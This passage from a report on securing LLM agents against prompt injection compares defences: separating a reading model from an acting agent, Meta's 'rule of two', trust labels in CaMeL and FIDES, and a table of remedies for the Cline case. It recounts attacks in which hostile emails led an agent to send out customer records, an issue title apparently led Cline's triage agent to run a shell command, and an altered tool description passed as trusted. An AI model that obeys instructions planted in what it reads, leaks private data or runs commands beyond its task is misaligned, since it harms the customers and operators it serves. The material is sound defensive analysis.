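One defense is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the email and fills in a form with a customer number, product and quantity. A separate agent with access to the tools sees only the form. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper that recommends restricting agents in ways like this so that they can't attempt arbitrary tasks. The separation fails if the form has a free-text field whose contents the second agent treats as an instruction, as the messaging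 agent did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. It also can't handle requests the form's designer didn't foresee.

Meta's security team published the "rule of two" in October 2025. As Maloyan and Namiot apply it, a skill may do only two of these things without explicit approval: process untrusted content, change stored information and communicate externally. The bicycle firm's agent does all three. If it could no longer send email, it could still record orders and leave draft confirmations for the staff.

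In this form, the rule would not have stopped Zenity's attack, in which the agent read hostile emails and sent out customer records but changed nothing. Microsoft's coding example uses a different set of three: untrusted text, private data and a public channel. Avoiding that combination would have prevented the leak.

### The four remedies in the Cline case

The call to prevent here was the shell command that a stranger's issue title probably led Cline's triage agent to run.

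| Remedy | Effect on the hostile title | Effect on ordinary bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate alone | Blocks the shell command | Blocks the agent's replies too |
| Narrow approval in advance | Blocks the command if the approval covers only a reply to the report | Replies go out at once |
| Queue for the morning | Holds the command until someone reviews it | Replies wait for a person |
| Reader separate from actor | The model that reads the title has no shell | Replies go out at once, but the agent investigates less |
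| No shell | The agent can't run the command | The same |

Removing the shell, as Khan recommended, is the simplest of these options and the least prone to mistakes. A queue would have worked only if someone at Cline had looked closely at the request, and nobody there had acted on Khan's warnings.

Every remedy that uses labels also depends on labelling the title correctly. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's prompt as trusted, and Cline's workflow put the title in that prompt. Neither would have treated the title as untrusted unless Cline had first moved it into a labelled tool output. Tool descriptions also count as trusted, so the altered description in Microsoft's invoice scenario would have passed as trusted.

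The agent shared a cache with the nightly release job, which an agent's security system would not normally cover. If the agent's gate had failed, the job could have rejected the altered files only if they had kept their labels in the cache and the job had checked those labels before publishing.
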